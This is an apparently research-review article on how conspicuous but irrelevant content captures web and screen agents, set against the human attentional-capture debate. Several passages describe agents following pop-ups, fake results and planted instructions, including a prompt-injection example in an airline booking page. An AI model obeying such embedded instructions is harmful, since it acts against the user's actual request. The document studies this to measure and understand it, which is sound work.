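# Salience Capture and Goal-Directed Attention in Learned Agents

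## What it means for a learned agent to be captured by salience

A learned agent is a program that acts to complete a task and gets its behaviour from training instead of hand-written rules. A language model operating a web browser is one example. Salience capture happens when something conspicuous but irrelevant to the task changes what the agent does. The idea comes from psychology. In *Attentional capture is modulated by stimulus saliency in visual search*, Forschack, Gundlach and colleagues (2022) give the everyday examples of a flashing warning sign and a ringing bell, which draw people's attention even when they are busy with something else.

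Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book the 9:40 flight from Lisbon to Oslo on 3 March. The airline's page contains three things irrelevant to the booking. A bright pop-up advertises a hotel deal, with a large orange button to accept and a small "No thanks". A paragraph under the timetable describes the airline's new route to Rome. The fare notes include a remark that someone on the web team left for a colleague: "Change the departure to Friday." A human clerk would close the pop-up and ignore the paragraph and the remark. The agent might book the hotel, enter Rome as the destination, or put the traveller on a Friday flight.

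The goal here is the outcome the traveller asked for. *Caution for the Environment* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, formalizes the problem. At each step the agent has a goal *g* and sees a screen state *s*, which consists of content that is useful or necessary for reaching *g* and distractions that are irrelevant to *g* and may suggest another target. A distractor is content in the input that the task does not need and that could draw the agent away from it.

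Irrelevant text can affect a model in different ways, though. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, use the question of which continent Greece is on. Neither "Japan is in Asia" nor "Messi is a football player" helps answer it, but only the first is likely to push a model towards a particular wrong answer. Irrelevant text can even help. When Niu and colleagues asked a small Llama model to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of", its top answers included "love" and "football", but adding a sentence about Russian in Russia before the prompt shifted them to Spanish. So the paragraph about Rome is probably more distracting than one about gardening would be, because it concerns flights.

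Salience is how strongly an item stands out from its surroundings, whatever the task. Among vertical bars, a horizontal bar is more salient than one tilted by 30 degrees, to use the example in *Salience-Based Selection*. Some authors instead define salience by its effect. *Revealing the stimulus-driven component of attention through modulations of auditory salience*, for example, calls it the property that makes a stimulus likely to capture attention. This makes it hard to test whether salience causes capture, because whatever captured the agent would count as salient by definition. Measuring an item's contrast with its surroundings before looking at the agent's behaviour makes it possible to refute the claim.

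An agent is captured when an item irrelevant to its task causes a change in its selection or action. The causal requirement is the difficult part of this definition.

### Gold, distracted and other actions

Ma and colleagues label each action "gold", "distracted" or "other". A gold action serves the goal. When a pop-up is in the way, clicking "No thanks" is gold because the agent has to clear the screen before it can go on with the booking. Accepting the hotel deal or changing the date to Friday is distracted because it follows the distractor. Other actions include valid clicks that serve neither the goal nor the distractor, and invalid ones, such as a click on a button that does not exist.

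Of these, only a distracted action is in itself evidence of capture, because it can be traced to the distractor. An agent that clicks on blank space may just be bad at using websites, so Ma and colleagues treat the rate of invalid actions as a sign of overall capability. SeeClick, a model specialised for operating screens, followed only about 2% of the study's pop-ups, the lowest rate of the ten models tested, but 91% of its actions were invalid. It often clicked the top right corner of the screen, apparently aiming for a close button and missing. It would therefore be wrong to call SeeClick the most reliable agent in the study because it took few distracted actions, or to call it highly distractible because it took few gold ones.

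Some stronger models made a different mistake when Ma and colleagues had them list the clickable elements before acting. They ignored the pop-up and clicked elements behind or beside it that were visible but blocked. In the booking example, such an agent clicks the 9:40 fare and nothing happens. It is still pursuing the goal but has misunderstood the layout, which is close to the opposite of capture.

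This sorting is only a first pass. An agent clicking at random would sometimes hit the orange button, and would do so more often on a page where most of the buttons belong to the advertisement. A pop-up might also confuse an agent into a meaningless click, which would be sorted into "other" even though the pop-up caused it. Psychologists handle the same problem by comparison. In the task described in *Measuring the dynamics of attentional capture in hand and eye movements*, people look for a diamond among circles, and on some trials one of the other shapes has an odd colour that is irrelevant to the task. People are generally slower and make more errors on those trials. Similarly, we can run an agent on the same booking with and without the pop-up. The distraction effect is the score without the pop-up minus the score with it.

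### What stands out depends on what the agent reads

Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, lists edges, colour contrast, brightness and motion among the features that automatically attract the human eye. Agents that look at screenshots respond to some of the same features. *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (2026) tested four agents on 48 variants of pages from five real websites. Background colour, item size, position and the clarity of an item's card strongly influenced what the agents did, while font styling, text colour and image clarity had little effect. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) reports that web agents frequently base their choices, and their stated reasons, on promotion banners and filter menus.

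Many web agents, however, rely mostly on the page's underlying structure, a nested list of headings, links and buttons. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) found that such agents go through the list from top to bottom and stop at the first suitable element. The agents noticed moving banners only by accident and could not click an advertisement that existed purely as an image. How bright something looks to a human is therefore a poor guide to how salient it is to an agent that receives no pixels. The hotel pop-up could be the most conspicuous thing on the page for a screenshot agent and practically absent for an agent that reads only the structure.

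In text, position can make a passage salient, as colour can for an object in a picture. *Lost at the End* (2026) gave models questions about images along with several retrieved passages, only one of which held the answer. Accuracy was 45.2% when that passage came first, 32.3% when it came in the middle and 28.6% when it came last. The later it came, the more often the models took an answer from a wrong passage. But language models reading long texts often do best with material at either end, and *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) notes that whether they favour the beginning or the end varies with the model, the length of the input and the task.

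Niu and colleagues found that merely appearing in the prompt makes any word more probable in the output, even a single word picked at random. They named this contextual entrainment. For one unrelated word, such as "Promotion" placed before a question about fruit, the probability could rise by a factor of 10 to 100. Such a word typically starts with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, so it usually remains unlikely after the increase, and entrainment may or may not change the answer. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect for whole sentences, on opinions as well as facts. On the airline's page, the paragraph about Rome makes the agent slightly more likely to type "Rome".

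Wording that sounds like an instruction can also distract a model. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu et al., 2026) asked models to translate, edit or extract from documents containing three stray directives of the kind found in real files, such as an editor's "(revise this paragraph)" or a leftover "Output as JSON". The directives were written to be inconspicuous, with no special markers, but models still followed them. The remark about Friday is this kind of distractor. When an attacker plants such a sentence deliberately, the technique is called prompt injection. One can argue that an imperative is salient because it stands out among descriptive sentences, or that salience is irrelevant and the model has mistaken the remark for a request from its user.

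### How attention weights work

Nearly all current language models, and the screen agents built on them, are transformers, and transformers contain a component called attention. The network first splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of words or patches of an image, and represents each as a list of numbers. From each token it then computes three more lists: a query, a key and a value. To update a given token, it compares that token's query *q* with the key *k* of every token it has access to, by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. It divides each score by the square root of the key's length *d*, and converts the scores into weights:

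*w*ⱼ = exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σᵢ exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ / √*d*)

The weights are all positive and sum to one. The network uses them to take a weighted average of the values, which feeds into the token's new representation. If the scaled scores for "9:40", "hotel" and "Friday" were 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and raising the score for "hotel" would take weight from the other two. A model repeats this calculation in parallel units called heads and across many layers. The formula has no separate term for the goal, and the traveller's request enters as tokens alongside the pop-up's.

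Attention in a transformer has less to do with human attention than the name suggests. Lindsay defines attention as the flexible control of limited resources, and observes that the transformer's version has no obvious top-down component to steer selection according to the needs of the task. Its closest analogue in psychology may be priming, as when reading "hospital" helps a person recognise "doctor" a moment later. *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention* (2023) tested the likeness with pictures in which one item differed from the rest. People spot the odd item almost at once, but the attention modules generally gave more weight to the other items or to the background. The study concludes that the modules group similar things together. *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Pan, Philip and colleagues, 2024) complicates this conclusion,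 since attending to dissimilar tokens can also supply useful context, but that does not make the mechanism more like human attention. In text models, the first few tokens of an input receive large weights even when they mean nothing, which *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) calls "attention sinks", so a large weight on a pop-up would not by itself show that the pop-up mattered.

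People and machines may still behave similarly, but the evidence for a similarity has to come from what the agents do.

### Capture and justified interruption

An agent should sometimes leave its task, as a clerk booking a ticket should when a fire alarm goes off. *Revealing the stimulus-driven component of attention* gives the example of someone chatting on a pavement, who does well to ignore the traffic noise but also to hear the tyres squeal when a car brakes suddenly. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI systems with people, lists both abilities. It describes a "delicate balance" between keeping to information that matters for the current goal and responding to new stimuli and changes in the environment. A test made only of irrelevant advertisements would not measure this balance, because an agent that ignored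 everything off-task would do very well on it.

In the booking example, the equivalent of the fire alarm is a browser warning that the airline's site is fraudulent. The warning is loud, interrupts the agent, and isn't a step in buying a ticket, but the traveller would certainly want the agent to stop. An interruption is justified if the person who set the task would want the agent to depart from it, given what the interrupting item reveals. By this definition, the agent is justified in stopping for the fraud warning, which undermines the reason for booking at all, but not for the hotel deal.

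An agent cannot tell a distractor from a genuine warning by appearance alone. One distractor generated by Ma and colleagues begins "Action needed!" and tells the user to open their email to verify an account, and a genuine security notice might look much the same. The agent has to judge where the message came from and whether it is likely to be true. Experimenters can label such cases cleanly because they wrote the distractors, but on a live website the label is often a matter of judgement. Sometimes the best response to a doubtful warning is to pause and ask the user. If actions are sorted into gold, distracted and other, this case needs a rule set in advance, or a sensible question will be counted as "other".

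### Three accounts and five questions

On the salience account, conspicuous items pull an agent's processing or actions towards themselves whatever its task. For example, an agent might click a bright orange button even though it has correctly identified the 9:40 flight as the one to book.

On the goal account, training and the current instruction already determine what an agent attends to, so a distractor captures its attention mainly when it resembles something the agent is looking for. The paragraph about Rome distracts the agent because it is about flights, and the orange button does so because it looks like the kind of button that completes a purchase.

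On the role account, the agent mistakes who is speaking and treats text from the page as if it came from the user. The remark about Friday misleads the agent, no matter how small the print is, because it sounds like the traveller.

These need not exclude one another, and each has an obvious favourite among the distractors on the airline's page. Psychologists have a long-running version of the argument between salience and goals, which Theeuwes (2023), in *The Attentional Capture Debate*, traces for human vision. For learned agents, five questions divide the accounts:

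1. **What do attention weights show?** If salience pulls processing towards the pop-up, some trace of that should appear inside the network before the wrong click. Attention sinks are a reason to doubt that raw weights are the place to look.
2. **What does scale do?** If larger models grasp the task better, the goal account leads one to expect fewer distractions. The role account leaves room for more, since a model that is keener to follow instructions may find them where there are none. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that larger models in the Qwen3 family generally resist distractors better, with modest returns, while Su and colleagues found larger Qwen3 models more easily led astray by stray directives.
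3. **What does reward teach?** Adeli and Zelinsky (2018), in *Learning to attend in a brain-inspired deep neural network*, rewarded a network only for saying correctly whether a kitchen scene contained a microwave, and it learned to direct its processing towards microwave-like objects. The goal account needs that to hold widely, including when something brighter is in view.
4. **What does training transfer to?** Ma and colleagues trained a model to favour text tagged as the user's goal. This helped against misleading chat messages and hardly at all against pop-ups, which is hard to explain if both work by the same mechanism.
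5. **Is resistance a separate capability?** It might simply rise and fall with general competence, in which case there would be little to gain from measuring it on its own. Burnell and colleagues treat attention as a faculty in its own right, but count it among the areas where existing benchmarks have large gaps.

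## The dispute over salience and goals in human attention

Psychologists have argued for more than thirty years about whether people can stop a conspicuous but irrelevant object from drawing their attention. The debate has produced four theories, each with its own laboratory task, and differences between the tasks explain much of the disagreement. Most of the tasks use a singleton, an item that is unique in some respect, such as the only red shape on a screen.

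### Capture by the most salient item

The case for salience rests mainly on the additional-singleton task, which Theeuwes introduced in the early 1990s. In this task, an irrelevant odd colour slows people who are looking for an odd shape. *Top-Down Prioritization of Salient Items May Produce the So-Called Stimulus-Driven Capture* (Benoni, 2018) describes a version in which people look for a green circle among green squares and report the orientation of a line inside the circle. On half of the trials, one of the squares is red.

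Theeuwes also found that increasing the display from five items to nine did not lengthen the search, which suggests that people took in the whole display at once instead of checking it item by item. When the odd colour was made less salient than the odd shape, the distractor stopped slowing people down. Their goal was the same in both versions, so relative salience alone seemed to determine whether the distractor captured attention. Theeuwes concludes that when people search a display all at once, their attention goes first to the most salient item, and what they are looking for matters only afterwards.

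### Capture by whatever matches the goal

Folk, Remington and Johnston reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 1992 with a spatial cueing task. In one version, participants watch four positions on a screen and identify the one red item among white ones. As a cue, dots appear around all four positions 150 milliseconds before the items do, red at one position and white at the others. The red dots mark the target's position on a quarter of trials, which is no better than chance, so participants have no reason to follow them. If the red dots attract attention anyway, participants should respond faster when the target appears there.

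People looking for a red item did respond faster. But a sudden burst of white dots around one position, with nothing at the others, had no such effect on them. The same cue did affect people waiting for a single item to appear suddenly. In Benoni's summary, an irrelevant cue captured attention only if its unique property matched that of the target. The theory is therefore called contingent capture. The capture is still involuntary, since someone looking for red cannot help being drawn to irrelevant red dots.

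Perhaps the white dots do attract attention, but the search is so easy that people recover before it slows their responses. Schmid and Ansorge (2022) tested this in *Novel tests of capture by irrelevant abrupt onsets* by making the search harder. Four white dots appeared around one of four boxes for 100 milliseconds, and shortly afterwards each box contained a letter, one of them red. The other letters were green and blue in the easy condition, and pink and orange in the difficult one. Responses took 505 milliseconds on average in the easy condition and 524 to 531 in the difficult one. Whether the dots had marked the red letter's position made no significant difference in either condition. The experiment had only 23 participants, though, and Schmid and Ansorge mention a similar one by Zivony and Lamy in which irrelevant dots had an effect. Things that appear abruptly may be harder to ignore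 than things that stand out by colour.

### Suppression of salient items

According to the signal suppression hypothesis, which Gaspelin, Luck and others developed, both sides are partly right. A salient item generates a signal that would attract attention, but people can suppress that signal if they know what they are looking for.

The most striking evidence comes from eye movements. *A Critique of the Attentional Window Account of Capture Failures* (Gaspelin, Egeth and Luck, 2023) describes an experiment in which people looked for a target shape, such as a diamond, among different shapes of the same colour. On some trials, one of the other shapes had a different colour. People's first eye movement went to the target on over 45% of trials, to any given ordinary distractor on 12%, and to the oddly coloured shape on only 5%. If salience always made an item more likely to draw the eye, people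 should have looked at the oddly coloured shape more often than at any given ordinary one.

A letter-probe task gives similar results without eye movements. On most trials, people search for a shape as usual. On the rest, a letter flashes on top of each shape and they report as many letters as they can, which indicates where their attention was. Gaspelin and colleagues report that people recalled 57% of the letters on targets, 15% of those on ordinary distractors, and an even smaller share of those on the singleton.

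More salient distractors can even be easier to avoid. *Signal suppression makes search less effortful* (Stilwell and Anderson, 2025) compared distractors whose color contrasted strongly with the other shapes, such as red among blue, with distractors whose color contrasted weakly, such as teal among blue. When people looked for a specific shape among assorted ones, they suppressed the high-contrast distractor more strongly and squeezed a hand grip harder to get displays that contained it. When the target was the only odd shape in the display, both kinds of distractor captured attention equally and the preference disappeared.

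However, people may not suppress anything in these experiments. Someone looking for a green diamond may give extra weight to everything green, and red items would then have the lowest priority without being actively rejected. Theeuwes cites an experiment by Lien, Ruthruff and Hauck that fits this reading. People took 688 milliseconds to find a green diamond when all six items were green, 677 when one of the others was red, and 641 when three were. Each red item seems to have left people with one fewer item to check. People also recalled fewer letters from the red items when there were three of them, although none was then a singleton.

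Favouring a known colour is a less convincing explanation when people cannot predict the colours. In *Unpredictable singleton distractors in visual search can be subject to second-order suppression*, Drisdelle, Zivony and Eimer (2025) drew the colours at random from a set of eight. Their results suggest that people can sometimes suppress an item simply because its colour differs from that of the other items.

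### Selection history

Someone who has spent an hour looking for red things may keep noticing red after the task changes. Awh, Belopolsky and Theeuwes argued in 2012 that such effects need their own category, selection history, because neither salience nor the current goal explains them.

The best-known demonstration is *Value-driven attentional capture* (Anderson, Laurent and Yantis, 2011). In the first phase, 26 people looked for a red or green target among items of other colours and reported whether a line inside it was vertical or horizontal. For half of them, a correct answer on a red target earned five cents 80% of the time and one cent otherwise, while green targets had the opposite odds. For the other half, the colours were swapped.

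After 1,008 trials, the payments stopped and the task changed. Participants now looked for the one unique shape among six shapes of different colours. The target was never red or green, and the experimenters told participants to ignore colour. On half of the trials, one of the other shapes was red or green. Responses took 665 milliseconds on average when neither colour was present, 673 with the low-reward colour and 681 with the high-reward colour. Neither salience nor goals explain these small differences. Every item had a different colour, so red and green did not stand out, and neither colour was relevant to the task.

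During training, people repeatedly selected red and green as well as earning money for it. *Reward can modulate attentional capture, independent of top-down set* raises this as a possible flaw, since practice in selecting a colour could produce the same distraction. But when Anderson and colleagues had ten people do the same training for a flat fee, the two colours did not slow them afterwards. Ten is a small group, but the result suggests that reward matters. In another experiment, just 240 rewarded trials produced the effect, and it was still present when people returned 4 to 21 days later.

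Past rewards can also add to the effect of salience. In *Learned Value Magnifies Salience-Based Attentional Capture* (Anderson, Laurent and Yantis, 2011), a conspicuous distractor slowed people more if its colour had previously been associated with a large reward, although this extra slowing faded over several hundred trials.

Researchers also disagree about what to call these influences. Egeth (2018), in *Comment on Theeuwes's Characterization of Visual Selection*, would put selection history under top-down control, and asks how long it will be before the three categories become a "quadchotomy". Gaspelin and Luck (2018), in *"Top-down" Does Not Mean "Voluntary"*, point out that psychologists typically call any influence of context, learning or expectation top-down, whether or not the person intends it. Anderson (2024), in *Trichotomy revisited*, acknowledges that the three-way division now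 dominates the field but proposes a single theory to replace it. Keeping history separate is useful for learned agents, because what an agent's training rewarded can differ from what its current user wants.

### How goals act on the brain

In the 1990s Desimone and Duncan proposed that objects compete for representation in the brain and that goals bias the competition. Recordings from monkeys show this bias in single neurons. Woodman (2026), in *Visual attention*, describes a cell in V4, an area partway through the visual system, that fires vigorously at a red vertical bar and weakly at a green horizontal one. If both bars are in the area the cell responds to, it fires at roughly the average of the two rates, so its activity doesn't identify what is there. But the cell fires almost as if the red bar were alone when the monkey is searching for that bar, and weakly when the monkey is searching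 for the green one.

The bias seems to come from memory. In experiments by Chelazzi and colleagues, monkeys saw a picture of the target and then a blank screen for about three seconds before the search began. Neurons in the temporal lobe that respond more strongly to the target stayed more active throughout the gap. Woodman also describes three connected regions that combine salience with task relevance: the frontal eye field, the lateral intraparietal area and the superior colliculus. Electrically stimulating the frontal eye field can shift a monkey's attention to a particular place.

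*What Can Computational Models Learn From Human Selective Attention?* summarises Corbetta and Shulman's division of the human cortex into two attention networks. A dorsal network, which includes the frontal eye field and the intraparietal sulcus, directs attention according to goals and expectations. A ventral network, in the right temporoparietal junction and ventral frontal cortex, responds to salient or unexpected events. When something new happens, such as a fire alarm going off, a connection from the ventral network interrupts the dorsal one, which might lead a person to drop their task.

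The theories disagree about what happens in the first fraction of a second, so the existence of both networks does not settle the dispute. To study this early period, researchers measure voltages on the scalp. Two relevant signals, the N2pc and the PD, are strongest over the back of the head, on the side opposite the item that evokes them. The N2pc is a negative voltage that occurs roughly 200 to 300 milliseconds after the display appears, and researchers take it as a sign that the person has attended to the item. The PD, short for distractor positivity, is a positive voltage that they usually take as a sign of suppression.

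Sawaki and Luck found that an irrelevant, oddly coloured letter produced an early positive voltage and no N2pc. They concluded that people had suppressed the letter before it could capture their attention. McDonald, Tay and Carson repeated the experiment in *Re-examining electrophysiological evidence for proactive suppression of salient visual distractors* (2025). Their 27 participants saw eight letters on each trial and pressed a button if one of them was, say, a small green H. The oddly coloured letter again produced a positive voltage, starting about 118 milliseconds after the letters appeared, and no N2pc.

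McDonald and colleagues then told 27 other people to look for the oddly coloured letter. If the early positivity reflected suppression, it should have vanished, because people should not suppress what they are trying to find. For letters in the upper half of the screen, it was about as large as before (0.31 microvolts against 0.38). It did not appear for letters in the lower half, where the N2pc is larger and may have hidden it, so the finding depends on the upper half of the display. They conclude that the early positivity reflects the letter's salience and not its suppression.

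This removes an important piece of evidence for suppression before capture, but it does little to support the salience theory. If the most salient item always captured attention, the irrelevant letter should have produced an N2pc. McDonald and colleagues think the results fit better with contingent capture and other theories in which people give extra weight to relevant features. They accept that a later positive voltage, in the same period as the N2pc, may be a real sign of suppression, since it changes with the instructions people are given. People may suppress some distractors and ignore others without suppressing them.

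### The attentional window and the way people search

A red square can capture attention in one experiment and be suppressed in another. Theeuwes explains the difference by the size of the attentional window, the area a person processes at once. When a target is easy to spot, the window covers the whole display and the most salient item captures attention. When the target is hard to spot, people narrow the window and search the display clump by clump, so a salient item outside the current clump has no effect. Most studies that found suppression used few items, assorted shapes or both, which makes the target harder to spot.

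Theeuwes tested this with larger displays, in which people looked for a specific shape among 12 or 20 others. The number of items hardly affected how long they took, and an irrelevant colour slowed them by about 65 to 80 milliseconds. With only five or nine other items, search took longer per item and the irrelevant colour did not slow it.

Gaspelin and colleagues object that a window narrow enough to hide the distractor's colour should also hide the target's shape, which would make the first eye movement random. In their eye-tracking data, the first movement went to the target nearly four times as often as to an ordinary distractor, so people must have been taking in information from across the display. Theeuwes accepts that knowledge of the target guides people even when they search one clump of items at a time. The two sides are closer than they sound, since both hold that people who know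 the target's colour can skip an item of the wrong colour.

The way people search is probably a better explanation for when a salient distractor captures attention. Bacon and Egeth distinguished between looking for a known feature, such as a diamond shape, and looking for any odd item. Someone looking for a circle among identical squares can find it by looking for whatever is different, but a red square would also match that search. Lien and Ruthruff (2023), in *Shattering the Attentional Window*, argue that this distinction, not the difficulty of the search, determines whether the distractor captures attention.

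Leber and Egeth tested the idea by training two groups differently and then giving both the same displays. The first group's target shape kept changing, so they had to look for the odd shape. The second group always looked for the same shape among assorted ones. Either method would work on the final displays. Gaspelin and colleagues report that an irrelevant colour slowed the first group by 20 milliseconds and the second by a statistically insignificant 6 milliseconds. Search was very easy for both groups, with each extra item adding less than 2 milliseconds, so a narrow attentional window cannot explain the difference.

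Theeuwes's results with large displays are the main difficulty for this explanation, because people had to look for a specific shape and their attention was still captured. But most of the other shapes were circles, so people may have been able to find the target just by looking for the odd one out.

Experience within a single task also affects what captures attention. In a study by Vatterott and Vecera, a distractor in a new colour captured attention during the first half of a block of trials but not the second. In Benoni's experiment, an irrelevant frame made the same position stand out on 70% of trials. On the remaining trials nothing stood out, but people still found targets faster at that position. The experiment had only eleven participants, but it shows how the effect of an expectation can look like the effect of salience.

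The wording of the task therefore matters in tests of learned agents, as well as the distractor. An agent told to press the highlighted button is looking for something that stands out, and a bright advertisement partly fits that description, whereas an agent told to book the 9:40 flight has a specific target.

### Combining the influences in a priority map

Many researchers now assume that salience, goals and selection history feed into a common priority map. *Selection history* describes the map as a space where bottom-up and top-down signals combine, with attention going to the highest peak. In *The Time Constant of Attentional Control*, Chelazzi and Santandrea (2018) add selection history to the same map, and the strongest combined signal alone determines where attention goes. On this view, the question is how much each influence contributes in a given task.

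Zhang and Cao (2026), in *From Visual Search to Movement Control*, estimated those weights from human eye movements. They give each item *i* in a display the priority

*F*(*i*) = *w*S·*S*(*i*) + *w*G·*G*(*i*) + *w*H·*H*(*i*)

*S* is salience, measured as the distance between the item's colour and the average colour of the display, on a scale from 0 to 1. *G* is how well the item matches the target in colour and shape, from −1 (complete mismatch) to 1 (complete match). *H* is a memory of where recent targets appeared, which fades with each new trial. The probability that a person looks at an item first is exp(*F*) for that item divided by the sum of exp(*F*) over all items. Transformers use the same calculation to turn scores into attention weights.

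The data were 114,232 first fixations, one per trial, from 333 people in 11 experiments. The fitted weights were −0.05 for salience, 1.34 for goals and 2.09 for history. Suppose a person is looking for a green circle among six items: the target, four other green shapes and a red cross. For simplicity, let the green items have a salience of 0 and the cross a salience of 1, and ignore history for now.

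| Item | *S* | *G* | *H* | *F* | Chance of first look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green circle (target) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.34 | 47% |
| Each other green shape | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12% |
| Red cross | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.39 | 3% |

The other green shapes match the target's colour but not its shape, so their goal score is 0. The red cross matches neither and is the least likely item to attract the first look.

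Now suppose the previous target appeared where one of the other green shapes is now. The model updates its memory by a factor of 0.59 per trial, so that shape gets a history score of 0.59, which adds about 1.23 to its priority. Its chance of attracting the first look rises from 12% to 33%, and the target's falls to 36%. If the target had appeared in the same place twice in a row, its chance would have been about 76%.

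Goals can change an item's priority more than history can, even though history has the largest weight. Goal scores run from −1 to 1, so going from a complete mismatch to a complete match adds 2.68 to an item's priority. History scores run only from 0 to 1 and can add at most 2.09.

Zhang and Cao fitted the model to 80% of the participants and tested it on the other 66. Those 66 looked first at the salient distractor on 7.5% of trials and at an average ordinary distractor on 14.6%. The model predicted 6.7% and 14.9%. It also predicted individual fixations better than a baseline built from how often other people had looked at each item in the same kind of display. The baseline did not include the previous target's location, which may explain much of the model's advantage.

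The model reproduces suppression almost entirely without the salience term. In the worked example, setting *w*S to zero raises the red cross's chance only from 3.1% to 3.2%. In the model, people avoid the cross because it is the wrong colour, much as they would if they favoured green. Zhang and Cao acknowledge that the model does not separate extra weight for target features from reduced weight for distractor features, so it cannot show whether people actively suppress anything.

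They also simulated a less salient distractor, and the gap between it and the ordinary distractors shrank from 8.2 percentage points to 1.9. The salience weight is too small to cause this change. The gap probably shrank because a less salient distractor is closer in colour to the target and therefore gets a better goal score.

All the data came from experiments in which people were looking for a known feature, which is where psychologists expect suppression. The near-zero salience weight therefore does not show that salience is generally weak. Zhang and Cao also left out trials with moving or suddenly appearing distractors, which people may find hardest to ignore. Fitting the same formula to the classic additional-singleton task might well produce a clearly positive weight.

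### A priority map that steers an agent

Zhang and Cao then used the same kind of sum to control a simulated agent. The agent tries to reach a goal in a square arena without hitting moving obstacles. It scores each of 360 directions by adding a salience term and a goal term. The salience term depends on how close the nearest obstacle or wall is and how quickly it is approaching. The goal term is highest in the direction of the goal and lowest in the opposite direction. Small neural networks learn to scale these terms, and another network turns the 360 totals into a movement.

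The agent learned to imitate a scripted expert from 12,000 examples with ten obstacles in the arena. Zhang and Cao also trained two agents without a built-in priority map on the same inputs and examples. One was a multilayer perceptron, a plain network of fully connected layers, and the other was a small transformer. Zhang and Cao tested all three agents under the training conditions, with 50 obstacles, and with ten obstacles at four times the original speed.

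| Test | Measure per minute | Priority map | Perceptron | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Goals reached | 60.6 | 36.5 | 53.4 |
| | Collisions | 0.2 | 5.1 | 0.2 |
| 50 obstacles | Goals reached | 15.2 | 12.2 | 9.7 |
| | Collisions | 7.9 | 57.4 | 16.5 |
| Four times the speed | Goals reached | 66.3 | 51.7 | 65.0 |
| | Collisions | 6.3 | 11.5 | 7.0 |

The agent with the priority map did best in the crowded arena, where the transformer had about twice as many collisions. With faster obstacles, the two did not differ to a statistically significant degree. The transformer finished training with a far larger error in copying the expert (3.593, against 0.004 for the priority-map agent), so more examples or a better training procedure might have helped it. The comparison is good evidence that a built-in priority map helps an agent learn this task from few examples, but not that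 such an agent would beat a well-trained transformer.

Zhang and Cao added the history term after training and set its strength by hand. When 70% of the goals appeared on the left, the agent drifted left by about 39 pixels, in an arena 800 pixels wide, before the next goal was visible. The drift disappeared once goals were equally likely on both sides.

In this part of the study, they use "salience" to mean the threat of a collision. For an agent whose task includes avoiding obstacles, an approaching obstacle is relevant, so reacting to it is correct behaviour, not capture. The arena contains no conspicuous but harmless objects, and an agent that senses only distances could not notice an odd colour anyway. The experiment therefore does not test resistance to irrelevant items. Testing that would require an agent that can see colour or brightness, and objects that stand out but never get in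 its way.

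## The case that salience captures trained agents

The salience account applies even when the user means well and nobody built the page to deceive the agent. In this setting, Ma and colleagues found that even the strongest models they tested sometimes followed pop-ups, fake search results and chat messages. But an agent can follow a distractor for reasons other than how conspicuous it is, and few studies separate the effect of conspicuousness from those other reasons.

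### Irrelevant sentences in text

The claim that irrelevant material distracts language models goes back to *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023). Shi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to grade-school mathematics problems and found that models did much worse on the altered versions. For example, a simple problem might read, "Maya picks 12 apples and gives 5 to Leo. How many apples does she have left?" The altered version might add "Leo's sister picked 8 pears" before the question. The answer is still 7, but a model may try to use the 8.

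But the added sentence has the same style and length as its neighbours, so it doesn't stand out. Nearly every number in a school mathematics problem matters, so a model that tries to use all of them is following a habit that usually works.

In *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested whether irrelevant text affects models more when it is presented as relevant. They asked vision-language models, which take images as well as text, yes-or-no questions about pictures, and added a random passage from Wikipedia. In one version the passage followed the question without comment. In another, a sentence introduced it as a caption "possibly related to the image". On the MME benchmark, the plain passage changed 4.3% of Qwen2-VL-7B's answers, while the passage with the introduction changed 42.0%. For InternVL3, the introduction made almost no difference (7.8% and 7.9%). The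 passage was equally irrelevant in both versions, so Qwen seems to have reacted mainly to the suggestion that it was relevant.

Wang and colleagues also measured how the passage shifts a model's preference between the two answers. They define the margin *m* as log P(yes) − log P(no), which is positive when the model favours "yes". The margin with the passage is roughly a linear function of the margin without it:

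*m*(with) ≈ *a* · *m*(without) + *b*

For LLaVA-1.5, on questions about whether a picture contains a given object, *a* was 0.55 and *b* was −1.05. If the model initially gives "yes" a probability of 82%, a margin of about 1.5, the passage lowers the margin to about −0.2 and the probability to 44%, so the answer flips to "no". Any "yes" with a margin below about 1.9 would flip. Only 2.3% of this model's answers on the benchmark changed, since flips happen mostly when the model was already undecided.

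A possible explanation is that the extra tokens take attention weight from the picture and the question, which weakens the original preference. Any added text would have this effect, conspicuous or not. Wang and colleagues present this explanation as an approximation that assumes the original tokens' scores stay about the same.

### Pop-ups, fake results and chat messages

For agents that operate screens, the main evidence comes from Ma and colleagues, who made 1,198 screenshots with distractors in four scenarios. GPT-4 wrote most of the distracting content, and real search results and product listings supplied much of the rest of the page. The table covers three of the ten models and gives the share of screenshots on which each took the distracted action.

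| Scenario | Screenshots | Distractor | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GLM-4v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up | 662 | A box with an advertisement, notification or alert | 6.5% | 11.9% | 59.1% |
| Search | 250 | A fake result among real ones | 2.4% | 3.6% | 36.4% |
| Recommendation | 176 | An invented product among real ones | 8.0% | 21.6% | 18.8% |
| Chat | 110 | Messages that suggest a different action | 19.1% | 20.0% | 0.0% |

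GLM-4v's rate in the chat scenario was zero only because every action it attempted there was invalid. Averaged over the four scenarios, the rates ranged from 6.8% for SeeClick, whose actions were also invalid about half the time, to 28.4% for GLM-4v. GPT-4o averaged 9.1%.

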